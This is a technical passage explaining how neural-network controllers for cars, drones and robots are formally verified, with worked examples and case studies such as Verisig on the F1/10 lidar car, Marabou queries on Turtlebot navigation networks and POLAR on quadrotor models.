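# Verified learned controllers for drones, small autonomous cars and robots

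## What can be proved about a learned controller, and what the proof assumes

A learned controller is a neural network that turns a machine's measurements into commands for its motors. Engineers train one by reinforcement learning, where the network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, or by imitation, where it copies the recorded commands of a human operator or an older control program. Researchers have used such networks to control one-tenth-scale racing cars, quadrotors (drones with four rotors), robot arms and taxiing aircraft. The networks often do well in trials, but trials cover only the situations that someone thought to test. For a machine that can hurt people or wreck itself, engineers would like a proof that it behaves acceptably from every starting point and under every disturbance, within stated limits.

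Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, trace this work to formal methods, which computer scientists use to specify exactly what a program must do and prove that it does it. Robots are harder to verify because their behaviour also depends on physical properties such as mass, friction and tyre wear, so any proof about a robot is a proof about the equations used to model it.

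### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical machine, or the equations that stand for it in a proof, the plant. Sensors measure the plant, the network turns the measurement into a command, the command moves the plant, and a fraction of a second later the sensors measure the result. Plant, sensors and controller acting on one another in this way form a closed loop. If x is the state (positions, speeds, angles), f the plant and π the network, and if the sensors deliver the state exactly, one turn of the loop is

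x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))).

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the right-hand side as a single function g(x). Closed-loop verification means checking what happens when g is applied to its own output, perhaps hundreds of times in a row.

Much of the research on neural networks addresses a narrower question, whether a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. The answer is of little use in judging a controller. Suppose the next state is x + 0.1u, where x is the current state and u is the command, and one network outputs u = −x while another outputs u = x. Changing the input by 0.01 changes either output by 0.01, so the two networks are equally sensitive. Yet with u = −x the state shrinks by a tenth at every step, while with u = x it grows by a tenth and is nearly seven times its original size after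 twenty steps. The difference comes from how the command affects the plant, so it can't be found by examining the network alone.

Low error against a teacher is not reliable evidence that a controller will work well either. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies networks that learn only from an expert's recorded runs, on plants where disturbances die away by themselves. It constructs a family of such problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In a simulation of one such plant, sending no command at all eventually beat every learned controller. These problems are a worst case, and sufficiently spread-out training data removes the effect. The effect was also much smaller in networks that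 commit to several actions at a time.

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its developers proposed compressing its very large rule table into 45 small neural networks. Many researchers then proved properties of single runs of those networks, for instance that they advise a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and closing. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks in a closed loop with a model of two aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable assumptions, they usually found a collision in less than a minute of computing by searching backwards from the collision states. In one collision, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks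 turned it back into that path.

### The properties

Stating a property of the loop requires a set of starting states and a disturbance bound, which is the set of gusts, pushes and modelling errors that the proof allows at each step. The reachable set at step k is the set of all states the loop can be in after k steps, from any allowed start and under any allowed disturbances.

Safety over a fixed time means that the reachable set contains none of the specified unsafe states up to some final step T. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. One of its twelve benchmarks is a car with a neural cruise control. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. A proof of this does not show that the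 gap stays large enough after those five seconds.

A reach-avoid property also requires the loop to reach a goal set, though definitions differ slightly on when. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) requires each trajectory to enter the goal at some step up to T. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) requires the whole reachable set to lie inside the goal at time T.

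A set of states is invariant if the loop, once inside the set, never leaves it under any allowed disturbance. When the loop runs in discrete steps and its rules do not change over time, it is enough to check that every state in the set leads back into the set after one step under any allowed disturbance. By induction, the loop then stays in the set forever. If the set contains no unsafe state, this proves that the loop is always safe if it starts in the set. A control barrier function, which is non-negative on a safe set, helps engineers establish this kind of guarantee.

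A control loop is stable at a target if states that start near the target stay near it and eventually settle there. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states that settle at the target. The usual proof of stability gives a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every trajectory. Neither stability nor safety implies the other, since a drone can hit a wall before settling into a hover, or avoid every obstacle but circle forever without settling.

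It helps to check which of these a paper has proved. The competition has a benchmark in which a cart balances a pole. Its specification describes the goal as stabilising the pole, but the formal condition covers only the interval from eight to ten seconds after the start.

### A worked example

Exact reachable sets almost always take too long to compute, so researchers compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set but usually includes some excess. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true one. Any unsafe states it does contain may lie entirely in the excess, so the result is "unknown" until somebody finds a real violation or computes a tighter set that avoids the unsafe states.

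A one-dimensional example has all of this in it. Let x be a small car's distance in metres from the centre line of its lane, and let u be the sideways speed that the controller commands every tenth of a second:

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1u.

The network should output −x, but it actually outputs u = −x + e, where |e| is at most 0.05. The car starts somewhere in [0.9, 1.1].

Substituting the command into the plant gives x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.1e. The smallest next value is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.805, and the largest is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995. The exact next set is therefore [0.805, 0.995], which is slightly narrower than the starting set.

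Now suppose that a tool first computes the range of the network's output and then feeds that range to the plant, forgetting which command belongs to which position. The commands lie in [−1.15, −0.85]. The lowest position with the strongest leftward command gives 0.9 − 0.115 = 0.785, and the highest position with the weakest gives 1.1 − 0.085 = 1.015. The result [0.785, 1.015] is a correct over-approximation, but its extremes combine a position with a command that the network never issues there. The excess then feeds on itself:

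| Steps | Exact reachable set | Position and command treated as unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | [0.805, 0.995] | [0.785, 1.015] |
| 5 | [0.511, 0.670] | [0.399, 0.782] |
| 20 | [0.065, 0.178] | [−0.838, 1.081] |

After two seconds the car is certainly within 18 centimetres of the line, but the loose computation cannot rule out a distance of more than a metre.

Suppose the car must be within 1 metre of the line after one step. It always is, but the loose interval reaches 1.015 metres, so the verifier returns "unknown". One remedy is to cut the starting interval into pieces and check each one separately. Two pieces lower the upper end to 1.005 and four lower it to 1.000, which is just enough to prove the rule. This takes very little computation with one state variable, but a common quadrotor model has twelve, and cutting each into four makes about 16.8 million boxes. The other remedy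 is to keep track of how the command depends on the position, and most of the ingenuity in the field goes into doing that efficiently.

The two methods differ more when used to prove that an interval is invariant. Take the interval from −0.05 to 0.05. From its upper end, the next position is at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.05, and by symmetry the next position from the lower end is at least −0.05, so the interval is invariant. When a method treats position and command as unrelated, its upper bound on the next position from an interval from −r to r is 1.1r + 0.005. This exceeds r for every r, so that method finds no invariant interval. Jafarpour and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with the same outcome, in which the plant is stable even without a controller and the controller only makes it settle faster.

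The same trouble appears at full scale. In one of the competition benchmarks, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds while it approaches another. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulated runs looked stable, but the set computed with the tool CORA grew out of control and the result stayed unknown. Of the 23 instances they tried, CORA's developers proved 14, found violations in seven and left two open. The way a network is trained can also affect how long the proof takes. For two controllers doing the same navigation task, the proof took about 412 seconds for the one trained in the ordinary way and about 2 seconds for the one trained using whole sets of states.

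Excess of this kind takes extra time and produces unknowns, but it never makes a false proof, whereas a wrong model can. Suppose the true error reaches 0.1 where the proof assumed 0.05. From the edge of the invariant interval, the car can now move to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.055, which is outside the interval, and a constant error of 0.1 moves it steadily towards 0.1. The guarantee fails even though the arithmetic was right. With the larger error, the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 is invariant, so a correct bound would have given a weaker but true guarantee. The source of the 0.05 therefore deserves as much attention as anything in the proof. A tool can bound a network's deviation over every state in a region, but an error measured on training data is not such a bound, for the reason Simchowitz and colleagues explained.

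Real proofs have many premises of this sort, some easy to miss. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second. Most of the competition's tools model a controller that reads the state at intervals and holds its command until the next reading. But immrax, one of the four entered in 2026, handles only a network that responds continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different system. The proof that CORA's developers obtained for the cart and pole covers only starting states in a box 40 per cent as wide in each dimension as the one the benchmark prescribes.

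### Three claims that share the word "verified"

A closed-loop proof shows that the network itself, acting on the plant model, has the stated property. After the collisions, Bak and Tran looked for conditions under which ACAS Xu could be proved collision-free. They restricted the aircraft it controls to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, and proved that no collision occurs. The proof applies to a modified system that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks receive them. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second, just below the proved range.

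A safety filter passes the controller's command when it is safe and otherwise changes it. A proof about the filter does not require analysing the network, so the network can be any size and can go on learning. Fisac and Akametalu (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, built a filter that can work with any learning algorithm. It intervenes only when the safety computation requires it or when new observations undermine confidence in that computation. Such a proof does not show that the robot will ever complete its task, since a drone that the filter keeps pushing back from a doorway is safe but never gets through. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes these methods from those that only penalise dangerous actions during training, which encourage safety but do not guarantee it. A controller can also have a filter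 without a proof. In *FAITH* (2026), the filter is itself a trained network that approximates an ideal one, and the paper states that its lemma about the ideal filter is not a guarantee for the deployed controller.

A statistical claim uses sampled runs as evidence that failure is rare. With enough samples, it can become a statistical guarantee, which bounds the probability of failure with a stated confidence, but only for the distribution that produced the samples. Estimates for ACAS Xu vary widely with that distribution. An earlier evaluation, with realistic manoeuvres and imperfect sensing, estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. When Bak and Tran drew starting conditions uniformly and removed the sensor noise, batches of 1.5 million simulations contained an average of 17 collisions with both aircraft at the same altitude, or about 1 in 88,000. For aircraft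 converging in altitude, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about 1 in 21 million. Most of these batches would have contained no collision, so an engineer who ran only one could easily have concluded that collisions could not occur. A search that finds no failure and gives no probability bound provides even weaker evidence.

### What counts as a test

All three claims can hold in the model and still fail on the real machine. Engineers call the difference between a system's modelled and real behaviour the sim-to-real gap, and only a test that includes something the proof left out can measure it. Simulating the proof's own equations may expose a programming mistake, but it can't measure the gap because the simulation shares every error in the model.

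A high-fidelity simulator is a separate, more detailed model that includes effects left out of the proof, such as motor delay, tyre slip or realistic camera images. Whether it is accurate enough depends on its purpose. A simulator good enough for a drone's hover may be useless for its flips. STAT COE, a US defence centre for test methods, follows the Defense Department in defining validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses.

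A physical test runs the controller on the real machine, with its real motors and delays. Physical tests also vary in how realistic they are. The National Academies' *Criteria for Technology Readiness Levels* puts parts joined in a realistic laboratory set-up at level 5 and a representative prototype working in a relevant environment at level 6, and calls the step between them major. For a learned controller, it also matters whether the network tested was the one in the proof, whether the runs began inside the set of starting states the proof covers, and whether the measurements came from the machine's own sensors or from cameras on the laboratory walls.

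Successful runs cannot prove a claim about every state, however many there are, but one failure inside the proved set shows that a premise was false. Fisac and Akametalu did their safety analysis on a point mass, which has no rotors and does not tilt. The real quadrotor still learned to fly without crashing while their safety filter was running, and it retreated safely when the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance in mid-flight. This is good evidence that the crude model was adequate for those flights, but a faster drone, or the same one in a gale, would need another test.

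## Safety over a fixed time: a racing car steered from lidar

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) at the University of Pennsylvania trained networks to steer a small racing car. The networks take only readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, and output only a steering angle. Most earlier closed-loop proofs were about networks that received a few exact numbers, such as position and speed. The group tried to prove that the car would get round a corner without coming near the walls, then had the same networks drive a real car round a real corner. They also tested the networks they had failed to verify, so the results show whether verification predicted which networks would crash.

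The car was an F1/10, which has an open design. O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues published the design in *F1/10* (2019) so that laboratories could run driving experiments that would be expensive and dangerous at full size. The car has a one-tenth-scale racing chassis with four-wheel drive, steers like a real car and can reach 40 miles per hour. It carries its own lidar and computer, so it can locate itself without cameras on the laboratory walls.

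### The model of the car and its lidar

Ivanov and colleagues described the car with a kinematic bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one and assumes that the wheels roll without sliding. It has four state variables: position (x, y), speed v and heading θ. With throttle u and steering angle δ, they change as follows:

x′ = v cos θ

y′ = v sin θ

v′ = −1.633v + 0.3266(u − 4)

θ′ = (v / 0.45) tan δ

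The fuller version of the model includes a slip angle, the difference between the direction the car points and the direction it travels. The group set it to zero because most verification tools cannot handle the arctangent in its formula, and they saw no significant loss of accuracy at low speed. They also held the throttle at 16, so the network controls only the steering. The speed then settles at 2.4 metres per second, where v′ is zero. That is less than a seventh of the chassis's top speed, and the model is reasonably accurate only below about 5 metres per second, so the proof does not cover the car at racing speeds.

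A full scan has 1,081 rays spread over 270 degrees. In a hallway with straight walls, geometry gives the reading of each ray. If d is the car's perpendicular distance from the wall and φ is the angle between the ray and that perpendicular, the reading is

d / cos φ.

Near a corner, a ray can hit any of four walls, so the formula has four pieces. The ray's direction relative to the corners determines which piece applies.

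Dividing by a cosine magnifies uncertainty about the car's heading when a ray runs almost parallel to a wall. Suppose the car is 0.75 metres from the wall and the computed set leaves its heading uncertain by one degree. A ray perpendicular to the wall gives a reading of 0.75 metres, and turning the car by one degree changes this by about a tenth of a millimetre. A ray 80 degrees from the perpendicular gives 4.32 metres, and one more degree increases this to 4.79, so one of the network's inputs is uncertain by nearly half a metre.

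The safety property to prove was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the hallway would drive for seven seconds without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. In that time, the car can reach top speed, turn right and get about halfway down the next hallway. The network reads the lidar ten times a second, so the proof has to cover about 70 steering decisions.

### How Verisig encloses the loop

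The group used its own tool, Verisig, which Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had introduced a year earlier. Verisig turns the network into a hybrid system so that an existing tool can analyse it together with the car. A hybrid system has variables that follow differential equations, and a set of modes with rules for jumping between them. The car and its lidar already have this form, with a different mode for each piece of the ray formula.

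A network with smooth activation functions can take this form too. The F1/10 networks use the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, at every neuron. Let z be the weighted input to a neuron and define g(t) = tanh(tz). Then g starts at 0, follows the differential equation

g′ = z(1 − g²),

and at t = 1 equals tanh z, which is the neuron's output. For z = 0.5, g climbs from 0 to 0.462. If z can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the set that g can reach at t = 1 is [0.380, 0.537], and computing sets of this kind is exactly what tools for hybrid systems do.

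Verisig gives each layer of the network one mode, in which all of the layer's neurons follow their equations together for one unit of artificial time. The system then jumps to the next mode, and the outputs are multiplied by the next layer's weights to give the new values of z. After the last layer, the result becomes the steering angle in the car model, the car moves for a tenth of a second, and the cycle repeats. This rewriting of the network is exact, so any overestimate in the final answer comes from the next stage.

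In that stage a tool called Flow* computes an over-approximation of everything the combined system can reach. It represents sets by Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an interval I such that f(s) lies in p(s) + I for every s in the starting range. To add two Taylor models, the tool adds their polynomials and their intervals. To multiply (p₁, I₁) by (p₂, I₂), it multiplies the polynomials and takes as the new interval

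B₁I₂ + B₂I₁ + I₁I₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are intervals that contain all values of p₁ and p₂.

In the earlier lane-keeping example, the polynomial keeps track of how the command depends on the car's position, which plain intervals do not. The starting position is 1 + 0.1s, where s can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The command is then −1 − 0.1s + [−0.05, 0.05], and the next position is 0.9 + 0.09s + [−0.005, 0.005]. Its range is exactly [0.805, 0.995], because the s in the command cancels part of the s in the position. Plain intervals gave the wider range [0.785, 1.015].

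However, only the polynomial part preserves the connection between the position and the command. At the next step, the leftover interval [−0.005, 0.005] appears in both as if they were unrelated, so it grows by a tenth when it should shrink by a tenth. Once the interval makes up most of the set, a Taylor model is hardly better than plain intervals.

Ivanov and colleagues first tried Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the range of starting positions into 13 pieces and proved for 12 of them that the car would reach the top with a reward of at least 90. Verisig returned "unknown" for the thirteenth, and a simulation from its far end earned a reward of only 88, which showed that the controller did fall short there.

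The F1/10 is much harder to verify, mainly because of the corners. A reachable set contains many positions and headings, and a given ray hits the near wall from some of them but passes the corner and hits the far wall from others. The two cases need different formulas, so Flow* must split the set and follow both paths, each with its own run of the network and its own motion of the car. Three ambiguous rays can produce up to eight combinations, though the geometry rules some out, and each remaining path can split again a tenth of a second later. In the worst case, the work grows exponentially with the number of rays. To limit the splitting, each proof started from a very narrow set, so that few rays were ambiguous at any moment, and the proof was repeated until the narrow sets together covered the 20 centimetres.

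### What the tool could prove

The group trained sixteen networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. TD3 is a later variant of DDPG designed to train more stably. The reward penalised hard steering outside the turns, partly because smoother networks are easier to verify. Each network received 21, 41 or 61 of the lidar's 1,081 rays.

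| Training | Neurons per layer | Rays | Networks verified | Width of each piece | Average time per piece |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 hours |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | 1 of 1 | 0.2 cm | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
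| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

The 20-centimetre starting range divides into 40 pieces of 0.5 centimetres or 100 pieces of 0.2 centimetres. The 41-ray proof used the smaller pieces and took nearly two weeks of single-core computing time, although the group ran many pieces at once on an 80-core machine. Two of the 100 pieces had not finished after 24 hours and the group stopped them, so the proof leaves out 4 millimetres of the starting range.

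The "not verified" networks may well have the property too, since the group found no path into a wall for any of them. The software crashed on one, and the group gave up on the others after ten hours on pieces one millimetre wide.

The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. The rest went on modelling the car and especially the lidar rays, so the size of the network is not the main reason these proofs are hard. The quickest proof in the table was for one of the larger networks.

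### What happened in the hallway

The group tested the twelve networks that take 21 rays on hardware, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. The hallway had reflective surfaces, and when one of these deflects a laser beam, the lidar shows open space where there is a wall. Each network drove ten seven-second runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with the hallway left as it was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is an easier standard than the 0.3-metre clearance in the proof.

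Ivanov and colleagues list the proofs and the runs separately. Combining the two lists gives these counts of safe runs:

| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All verified (7) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| All unverified (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, unverified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
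| TD3, unverified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the covered hallway, verified networks were safe in 91 per cent of runs and unverified ones in 90 per cent, so a proof did not help to tell a good network from a bad one. Ivanov and colleagues concluded from these runs that verification was "strongly correlated with safe performance", which is fair only in the sense that the verified networks were usually safe. The runs are better evidence for the model than for the verification, because networks trained on the model's equation drove well with or without a proof when the lidar behaved roughly as the equation describes. The lidar still did not match the equation perfectly, as the six crashes by verified networks show. The group attributes the crashes in this condition to lidar faults that the covering had not eliminated.

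With the surfaces uncovered, the verified networks seem to do better, staying safe in 67 per cent of runs against 58 per cent for the unverified ones. That advantage comes entirely from the training method. TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 uncovered runs and DDPG networks in only 22 of 60, and five of the seven verified networks were TD3, compared with one of the five unverified ones. The proof made no difference among the TD3 networks, but among the DDPG networks the verified ones did much worse, and one of them crashed in all ten runs. Two verified DDPG networks are too few to conclude that proofs do harm, but there is no evidence here that they helped.

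The effort that each proof required was a better guide to crashes than the verdict. The five networks that Verisig could handle in 0.5-centimetre pieces were each safe in nine of ten uncovered runs, while the two that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces crashed in 18 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network needs narrow pieces when its output changes sharply with small changes in its input, and such a network would plausibly respond badly to a missing ray. When they simulated four of the networks with five rays missing around the turn, two DDPG networks were safe in 24 and 51 per cent of runs, and two TD3 networks in 75 and 83 per cent. However, all five of the easily verified networks were trained with TD3, so it is unclear whether safety was linked to ease of proof or only to the training method.

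The group then tried training a network on simulated lidar faults, but neither algorithm produced a robust controller.

### Putting the faults into the model

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used 115 recorded drives from the 2019 experiments to model the lidar faults. They kept the ray equation for the ideal reading and added a network that predicts whether each ray is lost, in which case it reads the maximum range. They made this a yes-or-no prediction because the faults are abrupt. A network that output the faulty distance directly would also produce values between the ideal reading and the maximum range, most of which never occur. They then trained a second network, a denoiser, to turn a faulty scan back into an ideal one before it reaches the controller.

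Waite and colleagues' proof covers the car, the ray equation, the fault model, the denoiser and one of the 2019 controllers in a single loop. It shows that the car gets round the right turn safely when it starts in the same 20-centimetre range. The fault model causes a lot of branching, because a ray may be lost for only part of a reachable set. The proof needed 8,236 pieces, with an average of nearly seven paths and three hours each, or almost three years of computing on a single core.

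The guarantee is only as good as the fault model, and here the evidence is mixed. The version in the proof reproduced the exact pattern of lost rays in 87 per cent of the recorded scans. Waite and colleagues trained it on all 115 drives, which left none to test it on. Its average effect on the steering was close to that of the real faults, but in the worst cases the two steering commands differed by the full 30 degrees available. For a controller that had crashed in every uncovered run, the model predicted that 29 per cent of runs would be safe. (Waite and colleagues describe the four controllers they studied as already verified, but Verisig had not finished on two of them in 2019, including this one.)

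Even a perfect model of these faults would apply to only one hallway, and adding a mirror there could make it inaccurate. The controller in the proof was a TD3 network that had already been safe in nine of ten uncovered runs without a denoiser. It would be more interesting to know whether the denoiser prevents crashes with the controllers that did crash, and whether it does so on the car. Waite and colleagues left the hardware trial for future work.

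### Faster proofs and longer tracks

Meanwhile, in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021) made Verisig about ten times more scalable without losing precision. They replaced tanh directly with a Taylor polynomial and a worst-case error bound, so Verisig no longer had to solve a differential equation for every neuron.

*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, then addressed the leftover intervals. Before each layer, the tool rotates the coordinates so that a box fits the set more tightly, a step called preconditioning. When the interval grows beyond 1 per cent of the whole set, the tool applies shrink wrapping, which replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no interval. In the lane example, it would replace 0.9 + 0.09s + [−0.005, 0.005] with 0.9 + 0.095s, which has the same range and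 shrinks properly at the next step. On one F1/10 piece with 21 rays, Verisig 2.0 took 3,411 seconds and the older Verisig took 52,021. Verisig 2.0 can also process the neurons of a layer in parallel, but using 40 cores saved only about four minutes on this piece, as expected when computing the car and the rays takes most of the time.

A faster tool still proves safety for only seven seconds of driving. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, removed the time limit by dividing the track into straights and left or right turns of 90 or 120 degrees. The proof must show that a car starting anywhere in a segment's entry region reaches its exit region without touching a wall, and that this exit region lies inside the entry region of whichever segment comes next. By induction, the car is then safe on any track built from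 these segments, in any order. The reasoning is the same as for an invariant set, but applied once per segment instead of once per time step.

The car has no map, so an additional network uses the lidar readings to classify the type of segment the car is in and select the matching controller. It sometimes misclassifies the segment, especially far from a turn. The proof accounts for these errors because it covers all the networks working together. Dividing the task also made training easier. When the group trained single networks on a complete example track, none of them ever finished a lap safely.

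Verifying the four turns took about four years of single-core computing. Each turn needed 1,000 pieces, and the average time per piece ranged from roughly 6 to 12 hours. Much of this computing was needed because the controller reads the lidar only every tenth of a second, so the car may already be 24 centimetres into a new segment when it first responds. When the group ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough.

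The entry region is also very small. The group's algorithm found one that is 8 centimetres wide and allows headings within a range of about a third of a degree and only one speed, 2.4 metres per second. The group enlarged it slightly for the proof. The simulated car can return to such a small region at the end of every segment because the car model contains no disturbances. A single bump in the floor would probably make a real car miss it. The group tested this controller only in simulation.

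In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) abandoned exact lidar equations because realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when the environment disturbs them. For each kind of track segment, they count how often the perception network produces each output in each state across a dataset of scans, and put those frequencies into a probabilistic model of the car. This allows the network to be any size. The result is a probability that the simulated car hits the edge of the track or runs out of time, and it depends on how well the dataset represents the real surroundings. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) analyzes the same car with random noise on its 21 lidar rays.

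### Checking the network without a model of the robot

All of these proofs include equations for the car. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler method without such equations for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot. Each network receives seven lidar readings, 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of a target, then chooses to move forward, turn left or turn right. The group kept 780 of the networks it trained, each with a success rate of at least 96 per cent during training, so success rate, the usual measure, barely distinguished them.

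Amir and colleagues then used Marabou, a tool for proving properties of neural networks, to search all possible inputs for bad decisions. In one query, they looked for a set of readings where an obstacle is close ahead and the robot has room to turn, but the network still chooses to move forward. The query involved a single run of the network and no equations of motion, and it usually finished within seconds.

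Other queries look for loops in which the robot turns on the spot for ever. These queries require several runs of the network in a row and a rule for how the readings change between runs. The group avoided a full model by choosing a turn of 30 degrees, which is also the angle between neighbouring rays. After each turn, six of the seven readings move over by one place and only one is new. A loop of alternating left and right turns takes two runs of the network to detect, and a full circle takes twelve. The twelve-run queries often took hours, and some hit the 12-hour limit.

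Of the 780 networks, 752 could steer the robot into an obstacle it had room to avoid, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The policies that the group had flagged as flawed also behaved badly on the physical robot. A standard gradient-based search for bad inputs found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, so the exhaustive method was worth the extra computation.

This is a more practical success than anything on the F1/10, but it establishes something narrower. A violation is a concrete set of readings that the group could try to reproduce in a room. The F1/10 proofs instead showed that the model had no violations. Concluding from this that the car would not crash in the hallway was a further step, and a few reflective surfaces were enough to invalidate it.

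The result for the two networks that passed every check is much weaker than a closed-loop proof. It does not show that they ever reach the target, since a robot can also go round in circles while moving forward. The collision queries cover only what the lidar reports, so they too would fail if a beam were reflected. They also consider an obstacle in the path of only one ray at a time. Thirty centimetres from the robot, neighbouring rays are about 16 centimetres apart, so a chair leg can fit between them.

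## Proofs about neural controllers for quadrotor models

The hallway proofs were slow mainly because of the lidar. Most quadrotor proofs avoid that difficulty by giving the network the drone's exact state, but a drone in free flight has twelve state variables, compared with the car's four. Some proofs about quadrotor equations bound every possible flight for a few seconds, and others show that the drone eventually settles into a hover.

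### A one-metre climb

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a task that the yearly verification competition still uses. The state consists of twelve numbers giving the drone's position, velocity, roll, pitch and yaw angles, and turning rates about its three axes. Ten times a second, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons takes the state as input and outputs a thrust and two torques. The drone starts level and without rotation, within 0.4 metres of the origin along each axis and moving at most 0.4 metres per second in each direction. Its altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds, so the proof has to cover 50 control steps.

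While the drone is level, its upward acceleration is u₁/1.4, where u₁ is the thrust beyond what it needs to hover and 1.4 is its mass in kilograms. Torque affects sideways motion less directly, by changing first the roll rate, then the roll angle, the sideways velocity and finally the position. Any uncertainty about a torque therefore spreads through these four variables in turn.

The model has no wind, air resistance, motor delay or sensor error. The yaw torque is zero and the drone is symmetric, so the yaw rate, one of the model's twelve variables, stays at zero. The goal concerns only altitude, so a drone that drifted steadily sideways at the right height would meet it.

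### Joining the network to the drone

The simplest method bounds the network's commands and feeds those bounds to a tool that computes the drone's motion. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried this as a baseline in *POLAR-Express*. They combined alpha-beta-CROWN, a fast tool for bounding a network's output, with Flow*, the tool that Verisig used for the car. The computation failed after three of the 50 steps. As in the lane-keeping example, the bounds did not preserve which command the network issues in each state.

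CROWN-Reach, a newer tool by developers of alpha-beta-CROWN, preserves more of that connection. It encloses each neuron's curve between two straight lines over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. Combining these lines through the layers gives two linear functions of the state that bound each command from below and above. In the lane-keeping example, they would be −x − 0.05 and −x + 0.05. CROWN-Reach then substitutes the drone's Taylor model for x, so part of the command can cancel part of the position.

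CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. A polynomial zonotope is the set of points that a given polynomial produces as its variables range from −1 to 1. For example, the points (s, s²) form a piece of a parabola, and a box around it would include many points that are not on the curve. CORA passes such a set through each layer of the network and then through the equations of motion.

POLAR, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, passes a Taylor model through the network itself. Each neuron in the quadrotor's network applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which POLAR has to replace with a polynomial and an error interval. One candidate is the Taylor polynomial around the middle of the neuron's input range. The other is a Bernstein polynomial, which averages the function's values at evenly spaced points. If t runs from 0 to 1 across the range [a, b], the Bernstein polynomial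 of order k is

p(t) = Σ C(k, i) tⁱ (1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ σ(a + i(b − a)/k), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient.

POLAR computes both and keeps the one that leaves the smaller error after combining it with the incoming Taylor model. A polynomial that fits the sigmoid better can leave a larger error after this step. In one example in the paper, the Taylor polynomial's own error interval was 44 per cent narrower than another cubic's, but after the combination its error interval was nearly twice as wide as the other's.

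The second improvement, called symbolic remainders, limits how much the error intervals grow as they pass from layer to layer. If a square is rotated by 45 degrees and a tool encloses the result in an upright square, the new square is 1.41 times as wide. After eight such rotations, the enclosure is 16 times as wide, although the original square is back in its starting position. If the tool instead multiplies the eight rotations together first and draws the enclosure once, the enclosure does not grow. POLAR does the same with the linear part of each layer.

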